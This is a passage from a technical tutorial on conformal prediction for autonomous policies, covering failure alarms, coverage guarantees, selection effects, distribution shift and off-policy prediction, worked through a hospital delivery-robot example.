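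These errors are very small, but many of the forecasts were easy. In most tamarisk runs, the total settled in fewer than five of the 50 steps, so most forecasts came when the outcome was nearly certain. A constant forecast of 80% would also have had a low calibration error. Guyer and Dietterich did not test the uncorrected model's probabilities, so it is unclear how much the conformal correction helped.

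Some forecasts stayed uncertain until the last step because many runs had a total cost exactly at the target's limit. The tiny random noise added to break ties then determined which of those runs met the target. Moving the limit slightly to one side solves this, for example by setting it at 40.5 when all costs are whole numbers.

### The autonomy contract

Guyer and Dietterich want the system to keep updating this probability during the run. Under their "autonomy contract", the system works on its own but must report to the user if the probability of success falls below an agreed level, such as 99%. The user can then act while there is still time, for example by sending reinforcements in StarCraft or, for a conservation manager, by requesting a larger budget.

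If the delivery robot has a total cost of 22 after 20 steps, the remaining 30 steps may cost at most 18. In general, the robot has to estimate

$$\Pr\left(C_{50} - C_t \le 40 - C_t \mid s_t\right).$$

The agreed level can be lower than the 90% that the nurse requires before pressing GO, because stopping the robot halfway also loses something. Suppose recalling it loses 30 units. If the failure probability is $p$, letting it continue is worth $10 - 100p$ on average, which is better than −30 as long as $p$ is below 40%. A report at a success probability of 60% would then be early enough, if the nurse can respond at once.

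The response can also be automatic. When its alarm goes off, *AEGIS* (2026) passes control to a stronger policy for tens of steps. In the main test, the stronger policy was in control for 38% of all steps.

### Checking at every step

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Suppose the delivery robot's true probability of success stays at 95% throughout a run, but estimation errors push the estimate below the alarm level at 2% of steps. A single check then has a 2% chance of causing a false alarm. With 50 checks and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Errors at neighbouring steps usually occur together, so the real figure is probably lower, but calibrating each step separately can't show how much lower.

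Repeated checks can go wrong in the same way. If the robot continues whenever a check predicts that the next step is safe, and each check has a 1% chance of missing a failure, the chance of missing at least one failure in 50 steps could be as high as 50%. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that separate bounds for each step are insufficient because prediction errors can be correlated across steps in any way. One remedy it gives is the Bonferroni correction, which needs many calibration runs for 50 steps.

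Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, describes a similar problem in policy evaluation, where standard guarantees fail if analysts keep checking the data and choose when to stop. Chen and Weng's betting method avoids this problem because its guarantee holds at every stopping time.

For alarms, engineers can instead score each run by its worst step, as SQBOX does. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* takes the highest failure score from each recorded successful run and ranks these maxima to set the alarm threshold. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, a new successful run has at most a 10% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however often the software checks.

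A constant threshold is conservative if scores are normally higher at some steps than at others. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore lets the threshold vary over time. It uses one group of successful runs to compute the average score at each step, and a second group to determine how far above that average the threshold must be. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use the same kind of threshold to stop a run early when its predicted probability of failure is too high.

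Such thresholds limit false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which monitors language-model agents, applied a 10% false-alarm limit in 48 experiments, counting three repeats of each configuration. In 25 of them, the monitor raised no alarm. It had only a few risk levels, and successful calibration runs reached the highest one too often for an alarm at that level to stay within the limit. In its best setting, the monitor caught 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

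*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a robot monitor that keeps learning while in use. Its false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% across several simulated test suites, but between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together. On a suite of long tasks, only 48% of failing runs set off the alarm before the time at which the quickest successful run finished. The real robot had five calibration runs, but a 10% limit on false alarms needs at least nine.

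### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) limits the rates of both false alarms and missed failures. It uses a method called Learn-then-Test, which tries candidate alarm thresholds on recorded runs. For each threshold, it counts the successful runs that had an alarm at any step and the failed runs that had no alarm by the time of failure. It accepts a threshold only if binomial tests show that both error rates are within their limits.

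Suppose the hospital wants a false-alarm rate of at most 10% and a missed-failure rate of at most 20%, and tests one threshold at 95% confidence. With 200 successful and 50 failed runs, the threshold passes if at most 12 successful runs had an alarm and at most 5 failed runs had no alarm in time. Testing several thresholds requires stricter limits, and possibly none will pass.

This guarantee also protects better against an unlucky calibration set. With a chosen probability, every accepted threshold meets both limits, whereas the rank argument controls only the average over calibration sets. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that failure predictors built with conformal prediction met their bound on average, but many individual predictors did not.

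### Warnings a chosen time before failure

An alarm must sound early enough for someone to respond. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) considered a pilot who must abort a manoeuvre at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft's sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. To set the alarm, they first simulated aircraft with randomly varied characteristics until they had 50 unsafe flights.

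1. From each unsafe flight, they took the readings from 0.25 seconds before it reached the limit.
2. A linear model used these readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds later.
3. They gave each predicted state a score, which was its squared distance to the nearest state from another unsafe flight minus its squared distance to the nearest state from a safe flight. A low score means that the state resembles the unsafe ones.
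4. They ranked the 50 scores to set the threshold. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, and the alarm goes off whenever the current score is at or below it.

A new unsafe flight has at least a 90% chance of triggering the alarm in time. Checking at every step does not weaken this guarantee, because an earlier alarm also counts as a warning. However, it causes more false alarms, which the guarantee does not limit.

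Feldman and colleagues built ten monitors from different sets of simulated flights and tested them on 500 further flights. The average miss rate stayed below the target. Their score also caused fewer false alarms than every alternative except one based directly on the predicted sideways acceleration, which requires a known limit that the software can check in flight.

The main practical difficulty is collecting enough failures. If 5% of deliveries fail, a hospital needs about 1,000 recorded deliveries to get 50. With a miss rate of 10%, about 0.5% of all deliveries would fail without a timely warning.

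In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) add a warning system to a trained policy. The user chooses how long before a failure the warning must come and how often failures may occur without one. They prove that, for any policy, the rate of failures without a timely warning stays below the chosen limit as long as the calibration runs and later runs are exchangeable.

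A system that raised the alarm at the start of every run would also meet this guarantee, so a useful system must also keep false alarms low. Katz and colleagues propose a training objective for this purpose. In small Markov processes, where researchers can compute the lowest achievable false-alarm rate, the trained system came close to it. They also tested the objective in more complex simulations where computing that rate is impractical, including a walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles.

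A near-optimal false-alarm rate can still be high. If failing deliveries look like successful ones until the last minute, no system can give five minutes' warning without also interrupting many successful runs. In experiments that violated exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose fairly gradually. This is encouraging for a robot whose surroundings change a little, but the proven limit on that rate no longer applies without exchangeability.

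### Reassessing the run after a surprise

If the hospital has a simulator, the robot can also update its forecast by simulating the rest of the run from its current state. Doing this at every step takes a lot of computing time. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes doing it only when something unexpected happens.

Before the run, the algorithm simulates the task from the start state, reports a confidence in the outcome and stores the predicted states for each step. During the run, it compares each observation with the stored prediction using the *surprise index*, the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. If the prediction is a normal distribution, an observation two standard deviations from the mean has a surprise index of 4.6%. If the lowest index among the monitored features falls below a threshold,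 such as 5%, the algorithm simulates the remaining steps from the current state and reports a new confidence.

The first experiment used a simulated robot delivering cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid with craters and dust. The robot made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, assessing the goals once at the start worked as well as reassessing them during the run, and both were better than choosing a goal at random. When the obstacles moved at step 10, the robot made significantly more deliveries with event-triggered reassessment than with either alternative. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

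In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a surprise check took 0.003 seconds of computing time on average, while a full reassessment with ten simulated runs took 46 seconds. Across seven thresholds, more sensitive triggers gave more accurate confidence reports but used more computing time. However, accuracy here meant agreement with a simulator-based assessment made at every step, not with the robot's actual success. If the simulator were too optimistic, both assessments would share the error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

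Repeated checking does less harm here, since a needless trigger only uses computing time. A missed trigger is more serious, because the robot could continue with an outdated confidence report if the designers chose the wrong features to monitor.

The algorithm's error rate is not guaranteed, but engineers could add a guarantee if they can run the algorithm on recorded deliveries. They would note the lowest confidence it computed during each successful delivery, then set the alarm level from the ranks of those values. This would limit false alarms over the whole run, even with a poor simulator.

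## Checking that the guarantee applies to the run at hand

A band from SQBOX can have exactly the stated error rate and still mislead the nurse about tonight's delivery. That rate is an average over start states, and it includes deliveries the nurse would never start. It also holds only while the robot and its surroundings behave as they did in the recorded runs.

### Easy and hard start states

Call a run a miss if it leaves its band at any step. Suppose 80% of deliveries begin in easy start states, from which 2.5% of runs miss, and 20% begin in hard ones, from which 40% miss. The overall miss rate is

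$$0.8 \times 0.025 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.10,$$

so a guarantee with a 10% error rate is correct. If the band's upper limit is 40 in both cases and every miss is on the high side, the nurse gains an average of 7.5 units per run from easy starts and loses 30 from hard ones.

A *marginal* guarantee averages over start states, while a *conditional* guarantee holds for each one. Writing $B(s_0)$ for the band and $b$ for the run's actual behaviour, they are

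$$\text{marginal: } \Pr\left(b \in B(s_0)\right) \ge 1-\delta \qquad\quad \text{conditional: } \Pr\left(b \in B(s_0) \mid s_0 = s\right) \ge 1-\delta \;\text{ for every } s.$$

SQBOX's guarantee is marginal, even though its band changes with the start state. Dietterich and Hostetler call such bands "semi-conditional". They point out that every run from some set of start states could fall outside its band, as long as those runs make up at most a fraction $\delta$ of all runs.

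Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's 95% prediction intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach 95% coverage overall, as long as coverage for older patients was high enough above 95%. Vovk (2012) notes in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that if a method is wrong for 10% of men and no women, both groups can be unhappy with a stated error rate of 5%, because it is not the error rate for either group.

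### What no method can guarantee

The nurse would prefer a conditional guarantee, but no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. Suppose a method covered the outcome with 90% probability from every start state, whatever process produced the data. Vovk proves that its interval would then be infinitely long, with at least 90% probability, for almost every start state that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

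A robot might fail badly only when its battery charge is between 40.001% and 40.002%. A few hundred recorded runs would almost certainly include none from that range, so they would look just like runs of a robot without the defect. A method that has to be right about both robots must allow for such a failure at every charge level.

The proof does not apply to start states that recur exactly, because engineers can calibrate using only runs from the same start state. But this can take a lot of data. A 10% error rate requires at least nine such runs. The tamarisk problem has only $3^7 = 2{,}187$ equally likely start states, yet averaging nine runs for each would take almost 20,000 runs.

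Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, in which the guarantee must hold for every group of start states that makes up at least a certain fraction of runs. One way to meet it is to use a much lower overall error rate. If only 2% of all runs miss, then a group with 20% of the runs can have a miss rate of at most 10%, even if every miss falls in that group. With 199 calibration runs, lowering the error rate to 2% means using the 196th smallest score instead of the 180th, which widens the band. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that protects every group of that size can give an essentially narrower band on average.

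Useful guarantees are still possible for a limited set of groups, or under the assumption that similar start states lead to similar behaviour. Engineers therefore need to know which start states have high miss rates.

### Where the misses fell in two test tasks

Dietterich and Hostetler looked for such clusters in their two tasks. They used SQBOXCI bands with a 10% error rate, with 2,000 runs for the quantile regressions and 2,000 for calibration. They grouped the test runs by start state and used a binomial test at the 5% level to check whether each group's miss rate was significantly above 10%.

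For tamarisk, they formed 36 groups according to the numbers of tamarisks and native trees at the start of the run. Two groups had significantly high miss rates, but about that many could have been flagged by chance. Runs in one group started with two tamarisks and two native trees, and 12.8% of them missed. Runs in the other started with seven native trees, and all three missed. Three runs are very few, but the band may be too narrow there because, on average, fewer than one of the 2,000 runs used for the quantile regressions would have begun in that state, so the model had to predict from other start states.

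The StarCraft misses were clearly clustered. In 21 start states, the blue team had at least ten more units than the red team, and 13 of these had significantly high miss rates. Averaging the published rates over start states, which were all equally likely, gives:

| Start states | Number | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ahead by ten or more units | 21 | 20% |
| All others | 75 | 7% |
| Overall | 96 | 10% |

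The highest miss rate was 37.7%, for 20 blue units against 7 red ones. A commander who attacked only with a large advantage would face about twice the stated error rate. Because the band has both an upper and a lower limit, some of those misses may have been battles that went better than predicted.

Dietterich and Hostetler recommend that users inspect the runs that left their bands. If these runs are scattered across start states, users can reasonably treat the guarantee as conditional. If they are concentrated in one region, the stated error rate is misleading there.

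### Calibrating on similar runs

Dietterich and Hostetler suggest calibrating a region separately when misses are concentrated there. Suppose 159 of the hospital's 199 calibration runs began in quiet corridors and 40 in crowded ones. For a 10% error rate, the engineers would use the 144th smallest of the 159 scores from quiet corridors and the 37th smallest of the 40 from crowded ones. Vovk proves that the guarantee then holds within each group.

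Splitting the runs into smaller groups makes coverage vary more between possible calibration sets. The standard deviation would be about 4.6 percentage points for crowded corridors, compared with 2.1 when all 199 runs are used together. If the engineers discovered the problem with crowded corridors from misses among the calibration runs, they need new runs to calibrate the two groups.

Groups can also overlap. Tonight's delivery might belong to the groups for crowded corridors, night runs and low batteries. Barber and colleagues compute a limit for every sufficiently common group that contains the start state, then use the widest. This works well only if the collection of groups is simple relative to the number of runs. For example, the engineers could define each group as all start states within some distance of a central one. If a few numbers describe each state, the resulting bands can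 be close to the narrowest that this approach allows, given enough runs. But if each state is a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels and there are 1,000 runs, protecting all such groups is as hard as protecting every possible group.

Another option is to calibrate on the recorded runs most similar to tonight's. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) analyses a version that weights the nearest neighbours equally and ignores all other runs. It proves a lower bound on coverage at the given start state, assuming the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly nearby. A robot with a defect that appears only in a very narrow range of battery charge would violate this assumption. Using fewer neighbours makes them more similar to tonight's run but leaves less data to set the limit.

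*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) contrasts this local weighting with methods that improve the score, such as conformalized quantile regression. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other ways to improve coverage for particular inputs, including estimating the full distribution of outcomes for each input.

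Improving the score may require a better model, not just more runs. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a sine curve. Even with unlimited data, the intervals cover too few outcomes where the line fits badly and too many where it fits well. If queues at the lift raise costs only above a certain length, a model in which costs rise steadily with queue length could have the same problem.

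### Starting only the runs that look good

The nurse can also change the error rate by deciding which runs to start. Suppose the nurse presses GO only when the band stays below 40, and that this happens for a fraction $f$ of deliveries. Then

$$f \cdot \Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{GO}) = \Pr(\text{miss and GO}) \le \Pr(\text{miss}) \le \delta,$$

and dividing by $f$ gives

$$\Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{GO}) \le \frac{\delta}{f}.$$

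For a 10% error rate, the limits are:

| Fraction of deliveries started | Highest possible miss rate among them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% |

In the worst case, every miss is among the runs the nurse starts. Selection can also lower the miss rate. A nurse who started only the easy deliveries from the earlier example would see misses in 2.5% of runs. But a low upper limit can mean either that the delivery is easy or that the model has underestimated its cost, so choosing deliveries with low limits selects for both.

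The effect can be large. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which conformal prediction had a nominal error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the compounds it predicted to be active were inactive. By the formula above, this can happen only if the method predicted activity for at most about 3% of compounds.

If the nurse starts half of all deliveries at a 10% error rate, up to 20% of those could miss. If all those misses also cost more than 40, the nurse would lose an average of 10 units per run. Halving the error rate to 5% lowers the 20% limit by less than half, because the bands get wider and fewer of them stay below 40. If only 40% of deliveries still qualified, the limit would be $0.05/0.40 = 12.5\%$, which is still above the nurse's break-even point.

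### Recalibrating for the selected runs

Jin and Ren's method, JOMI, gives a guarantee specifically for the selected cases. It calibrates only on recorded runs that the same rule would have selected, which they call the *reference set*.

This is simple if the rule depends only on the start state, such as "press GO if the model predicts a cost below 30". If 99 of the 199 calibration runs pass this rule, the engineers use the 90th smallest of those 99 scores. The resulting band has a miss rate of at most 10% among deliveries that pass.

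If the nurse's rule depends on a conformal band, the problem is harder because the calibration runs also determine the band's width. JOMI swaps each calibration run in turn with tonight's run, as if the recorded run were about to start and tonight's were already in the archive. If the rule would still give GO, JOMI adds the recorded run to the reference set. Tonight's cost is unknown, so in principle the software has to repeat this for every possible cost. But each swap moves the band's cut-off by at most one rank, so Jin and Ren can use a shortcut that makes the final band only slightly wider than necessary.

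The proof for JOMI requires exchangeable runs and a selection rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration runs. In tests on drug-discovery and health-risk data, ordinary conformal intervals covered the selected cases too often or too rarely, depending on the rule, while JOMI's intervals covered them at the target rate.

Acting on the new band can create another selection problem. Suppose the first band ends at 38, so the delivery passes, but JOMI's band ends at 46. If a nurse then decides against the delivery because of JOMI's band, the nurse has applied a second selection rule, and JOMI's guarantee does not cover the deliveries that pass both rules.

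A nurse with a fixed limit of 40 can avoid this by choosing the whole GO rule in advance and testing it on separate recorded runs. If 99 of those runs pass the rule and 4 of the 99 cost more than 40, the exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate among started runs is 9.0% at 95% confidence, just below the break-even point. This bound applies to the nurse's actual decision, but it is still an average over all deliveries that pass the rule.

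Engineers may also want to choose among bands from several models, for example by taking the narrowest. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) shows how to do this with a selection procedure whose choice depends only weakly on the data. Two numbers, $\eta$ and $\tau$, measure this dependence. To keep the final error rate at $\delta$, each band needs an error rate of $(\delta - \tau)e^{-\eta}$. With $\delta = 0.10$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this is about 5.5%.

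### When conditions change

The guarantee assumes that tonight's delivery comes from the same process as the recorded ones. But a hospital may open a new ward, a sensor may deteriorate, or an update may change the policy. Any of these can make tonight's run no longer exchangeable with the recorded runs, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) identifies three types of method for such changes: weighted, robust and online.

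Weighted methods are for *covariate shift*, in which the mix of start states changes but behaviour from each start state does not. Suppose hard starts rise from 20% to 40% of deliveries. With the old bands, the overall miss rate rises to $0.6 \times 0.025 + 0.4 \times 0.40 = 17.5\%$.

The engineers can correct for this by giving each calibration run a weight $w_i$, which is the new probability of its start state divided by the old one. Each hard run then counts as two runs, and each easy one as 0.75. The limit is the smallest recorded score $c$ for which

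$$\sum_{i:\, c_i \le c} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{\text{tonight}}\right).$$

If all weights are equal, this gives the usual rank. The hospital can estimate the weights from the start states of recent requests, without knowing how those deliveries turned out, but estimated weights make the guarantee approximate. The method needs records of every kind of start that now occurs, so it doesn't work for a ward that has just opened. Its guarantee is still an average, taken over the new mix of start states.

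Robust methods also allow behaviour from a given start state to change, but the user must specify by how much. A simple version assumes that no event's probability has risen by more than 3 percentage points. To keep the error rate at 10%, the engineers calibrate at 7%, using the 186th smallest of 199 scores instead of the 180th. Other versions assume a limit on how far each measured outcome can move and widen the band accordingly.

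Engineers cannot tell from the existing data whether the chosen limit is large enough, and the same is true of the safety margin for a simulator. They could look at how much the miss rate varied between past months, but the next change may be bigger.

### When people react to a new policy

A new policy can change the robot's surroundings as well as its behaviour. For example, if a delivery robot moves faster, visitors may stop walking in front of it or step aside later than before.

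Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues study this problem with a car and a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps clear of everything within a radius $r$ of it. Conformal prediction sets $r$ from past prediction errors. But a smaller radius lets the car drive closer, which can change how the pedestrian walks and make those errors out of date.

Their method updates the radius in stages. At each stage, the car runs its current policy many times, and conformal prediction computes the radius $q$ needed for that policy. The radius for the next policy is $q$ plus an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction:

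$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|.$$

The constant $\kappa$ bounds how strongly a change in the radius affects the pedestrian's path, by way of the car's policy. Suppose the old radius was 2 metres, the data suggest that 1.2 metres would be enough, and $\kappa = 0.25$. The new radius is then 1.36 metres, because the change of 0.64 metres requires an allowance of 0.16 metres. If the data instead suggest that 2.3 metres is needed, the new radius is 2.4 metres.

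If the first policy is safe and the bound on people's reactions is correct, each new policy is safe with the chosen probability, apart from a small chance of an unlucky calibration set. The formula for the radius requires $\kappa < 1$, and the proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa < 1/3$.

The evidence so far comes from a small simulation with five time steps, in which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 runs per stage and a 10% error rate. The radius settled after a few stages, and coverage stayed on target. However, $\kappa$ was sometimes above 1, so they estimated it and treated it as a setting to tune, which the proof does not allow. Their policies were also fixed sequences of controls, whereas a learned policy usually responds to what it observes. A hospital would struggle to prove a bound on how strongly visitors react to its robot. It would do better to test the new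 policy under supervision and calibrate on those runs.

### Adjusting the band after every run

Online methods need no assumption about how conditions change. They widen the band after each miss and narrow it slightly after each run that stays inside. If $m_t$ is the margin added to the model's predicted upper limit for delivery $t$, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the update is

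$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \delta).$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and a step size of $\eta = 1$, each miss adds 0.9 units to the margin and every other run subtracts 0.1. The margin stays level only if one run in ten misses. Adding up the updates over $T$ runs gives

$$\text{miss rate} = \delta + \frac{m_{T+1} - m_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

The margin cannot keep growing, because once it is larger than the model's largest possible error, no run misses. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, show that if errors are always between 0 and $B$, the miss rate over any $W$ consecutive predictions is at most

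$$\delta + \frac{B+\eta}{\eta\,W}.$$

For $B = 50$ and $\eta = 1$, the limit is 15.1% over 1,000 deliveries and 61% over 100. Increasing $\eta$ to 5 lowers the limit over 1,000 deliveries to 11.1%, but each miss then widens the band by 4.5 units.

The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to tonight's delivery. If one delivery in ten is in a crowded corridor, the method could miss all of those and cover all the others. The method also needs to observe the outcome of each run.

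The long-run guarantee has the advantage of holding for any sequence of runs. If the hospital updates the margin only after deliveries that the nurse starts, the guarantee applies to exactly those deliveries, whatever rule the nurse uses to choose them. But if the band becomes so wide that the nurse stops using the robot, the updates also stop.

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of update directly to decisions, adjusting how cautious a robot is so that its average loss stays near a chosen limit. This requires an "eventually safe" option, meaning that if the robot stays cautious enough for long enough, its average loss will be low. A nurse who can carry the item by hand has such an option. In a test with recorded pedestrian movements, the robot avoided collisions only if the update's step size was large enough for it to adapt quickly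 to people nearby.

Huang, Sharma and colleagues used online updates to switch between a fast driving policy and a safe one. They trained both on a simulated highway at speeds of up to 30 metres per second, then raised the maximum. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds:

| Maximum speed | Average run, fast policy | Average run, switching |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 33.6 s | 38.7 s |
| 40 m/s | 19.4 s | 37.8 s |
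| 50 m/s | 13.3 s | 34.9 s |

Switching kept the car on the road much longer when conditions changed, although the car drove more slowly. At the highest maximum, its average speed was 25.3 metres per second, compared with 36.0 for the fast policy. A policy trained with the online error estimate as an input did worse than simple switching, and its runs averaged 20.1 seconds at that maximum.

### Checks before relying on the band

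Before using a band with a 10% error rate to decide about tonight's delivery, the hospital should make these checks:

1. Confirm that the policy, software and sensors are the same as in the calibration runs. If any of them has changed, calibrate again with new runs.
2. Count the calibration runs that began in situations like tonight's. Fewer than nine are too few for a separate limit at this error rate.
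3. Sort the misses by start state, using runs that played no part in fitting or calibration. Ten or more misses among 50 runs in a group are a warning, since a true rate of 10% would produce that many only 2.5% of the time. But a group with a true rate of 20% would pass this test 44% of the time, so small groups need more runs.
4. Write down the rule for pressing GO and apply it to recorded runs that were not used to design it. Count misses and failures only among the runs that pass.
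5. Compare the start states of recent requests with those in the calibration runs. If only the mix has changed, reweight the runs. If there are new kinds of start, collect runs from them first.
6. Find out whether people now behave differently around the robot. If they do, make supervised runs under the new conditions and recalibrate.
7. Keep counting misses among the deliveries that the nurse actually starts. If the rate rises clearly above 10%, stop relying on the band until the engineers have found the cause.

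## Obtaining guarantees without recorded runs of the policy

Calibration needs recorded runs of the policy, and a newly trained policy has none. Until the hospital collects some, it may have runs of an older policy, a model of the robot and its surroundings, or the demonstrations that the new policy learned from. Each of these can support some kind of guarantee.

### Runs of an older policy

*Off-policy* prediction uses runs of one policy to predict the behaviour of another. Each recorded run gets a weight, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The probability of a run depends on how likely the policy was to choose each action and how likely each next state was to follow. The next-state probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel:

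$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The engineers therefore only need to know the probability with which each policy chooses each recorded action, not how visitors or lifts behave.

Suppose the hospital has 200 runs of the old policy, and the two policies differ only in one random choice of route per delivery:

| Route | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Recorded runs | Total weight |
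|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 160 | 80 |
| Back corridor | 20% | 60% | 3 | 40 | 120 |

The engineers can then set the limit as they did for a changed mix of start states. For a 10% error rate, the runs at or below the limit must make up at least 90% of the total weight, which includes tonight's run. Nobody knows tonight's route yet, so a cautious engineer gives tonight's run the larger weight, 3. The total is then 203, and the recorded runs above the limit can have a combined weight of at most 17.3. If the runs with the highest costs all took the back corridor, only five of them could be above the limit, compared with 19 if the runs were not weighted.

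Weighting also makes the data less informative. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted runs are as informative as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ equally weighted runs, which is 100 here.

The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. If the old policy had always used the main corridor, its records would contain nothing about the back one. This rules out many learned policies as the source of the records, because they always choose the same action in the same state.

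In *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) use such weights to predict the total reward of a run. They average the weights of runs with the same start state and total reward. The weight of the next run then depends on its unknown total reward, so they check each possible total separately and form the prediction interval from those that pass. With exact weights, the interval has coverage of at least $1-\delta$, averaged over start states and calibration sets. With estimated weights, coverage can fall by up to half the average error in the weights. If that error is 0.1, a 90% guarantee becomes 85%.

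The interval also has to move when the new policy does better or worse than the old one. The usual correction for quantile regression extends the interval by the same amount at both ends. If the old policy's costs range from 20 to 30 and the new policy's from 10 to 20, the interval has to grow to 10–40 to include the new costs. Foffano and colleagues correct each end separately, using half of the error rate for each. The interval can then shift to 10–20 without getting wider.

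### Why long runs are a problem

Each run's weight is a product over all its steps, so it can become very large or very small. If every action in a run is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the weight is 1.1 after one step but $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ after 50. If every action is 0.9 times as likely, the weight after 50 steps is about 0.005.

Most runs contain some actions that the new policy favours and some that it avoids, so few weights are this extreme. But even moderate differences between policies add up. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions at each of 50 steps, while the new one prefers the first:

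| New policy's probability of the first action | Largest possible weight | Equally weighted runs as informative as 199 recorded ones |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 117 | 121 |
| 60% | 9,100 | 28 |
| 70% | 20 million | 0.1 |

Even in the first row, a cautious engineer could not set a finite limit with 199 runs, because tonight's run might have a weight of 117. For a 10% error rate, the weights of the recorded runs would then have to total at least nine times that. Since weights average 1, this takes about 1,060 runs. In the second row, it takes about 82,000.

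*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (2022) avoids these extreme weights by selecting runs, but it also becomes impractical over long horizons. At each recorded step, the method draws a second action, with probabilities proportional to the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's. It keeps the run only if every draw matches the recorded action. For a given start state, the outcomes of the kept runs are distributed as they would be under the new policy. When the old policy's probabilities are known, the coverage guarantee holds for any number of runs. But if the old policy chose evenly between two actions, each draw has a 50% chance of matching, so only about six of 200 five-step runs would remain. With 50 steps, about one run in $10^{15}$ would remain.

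Foffano and colleagues tested their method on an inventory problem in which a policy orders up to 10 items each day and demand varies at random. The old policy chose at random 40% of the time and otherwise ordered the best amount. The new policies did the same, but with rates of random choice ranging from 15% to 65%. By the paper's formula, the largest weight for the 15% policy is about 450 over 20 steps and about 200,000 over 40.

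The target was 90% coverage, and each result was averaged over 30 repetitions of 2,000 start states. Over 20 steps, the symmetric correction reached the target for every new policy but needed wide intervals. The separate corrections gave better coverage with narrower intervals. Over 40 steps, a comparison method that used the weights without conformal calibration reached 90% only when the two policies were almost the same. All the conformal versions had better coverage than that method.

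This makes off-policy prediction most useful for short runs or small updates to a policy that already makes some random choices. A hospital could introduce such choices by letting the old policy occasionally vary its route.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

Instead of predicting what a very different policy will do, engineers can restrict it until the old records are informative enough. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy whose average failure rate is acceptable, and a new policy that has been trained to perform better. They combine the two as

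$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \min\{\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s),\;\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid s)\,\}.$$

A small $\beta$ gives a policy close to the safe one, and a large $\beta$ gives the new one. For example, this is how the robot might choose what to do when a trolley blocks its way, with $\beta = 2$:

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Smaller value | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
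| Wait | 70% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Take a detour | 25% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Squeeze past | 5% | 50% | 10% | 17% |

The combined policy squeezes past more often than the safe one but much less often than the new one.

To choose $\beta$, the software starts with a small value and raises it in steps. At each value, it weights the safe policy's recorded runs and estimates the failure rate. To be cautious, it adds one imaginary failed run with the largest possible weight. Suppose 4 of 200 recorded runs failed and the limit is 10%. At one value of $\beta$, the failed runs have a weight of 2 each, the largest possible weight is 6 and the weights of all the recorded runs add up to 200. The estimate is then $(8+6)/(200+6) = 6.8\%$. At the next value, the failed runs have a weight of 3 each, the largest possible weight is 10 and the recorded weights still add up to 200, so the estimate is $22/210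 = 10.5\%$. This exceeds the limit, so the search stops and the robot uses the previous value.

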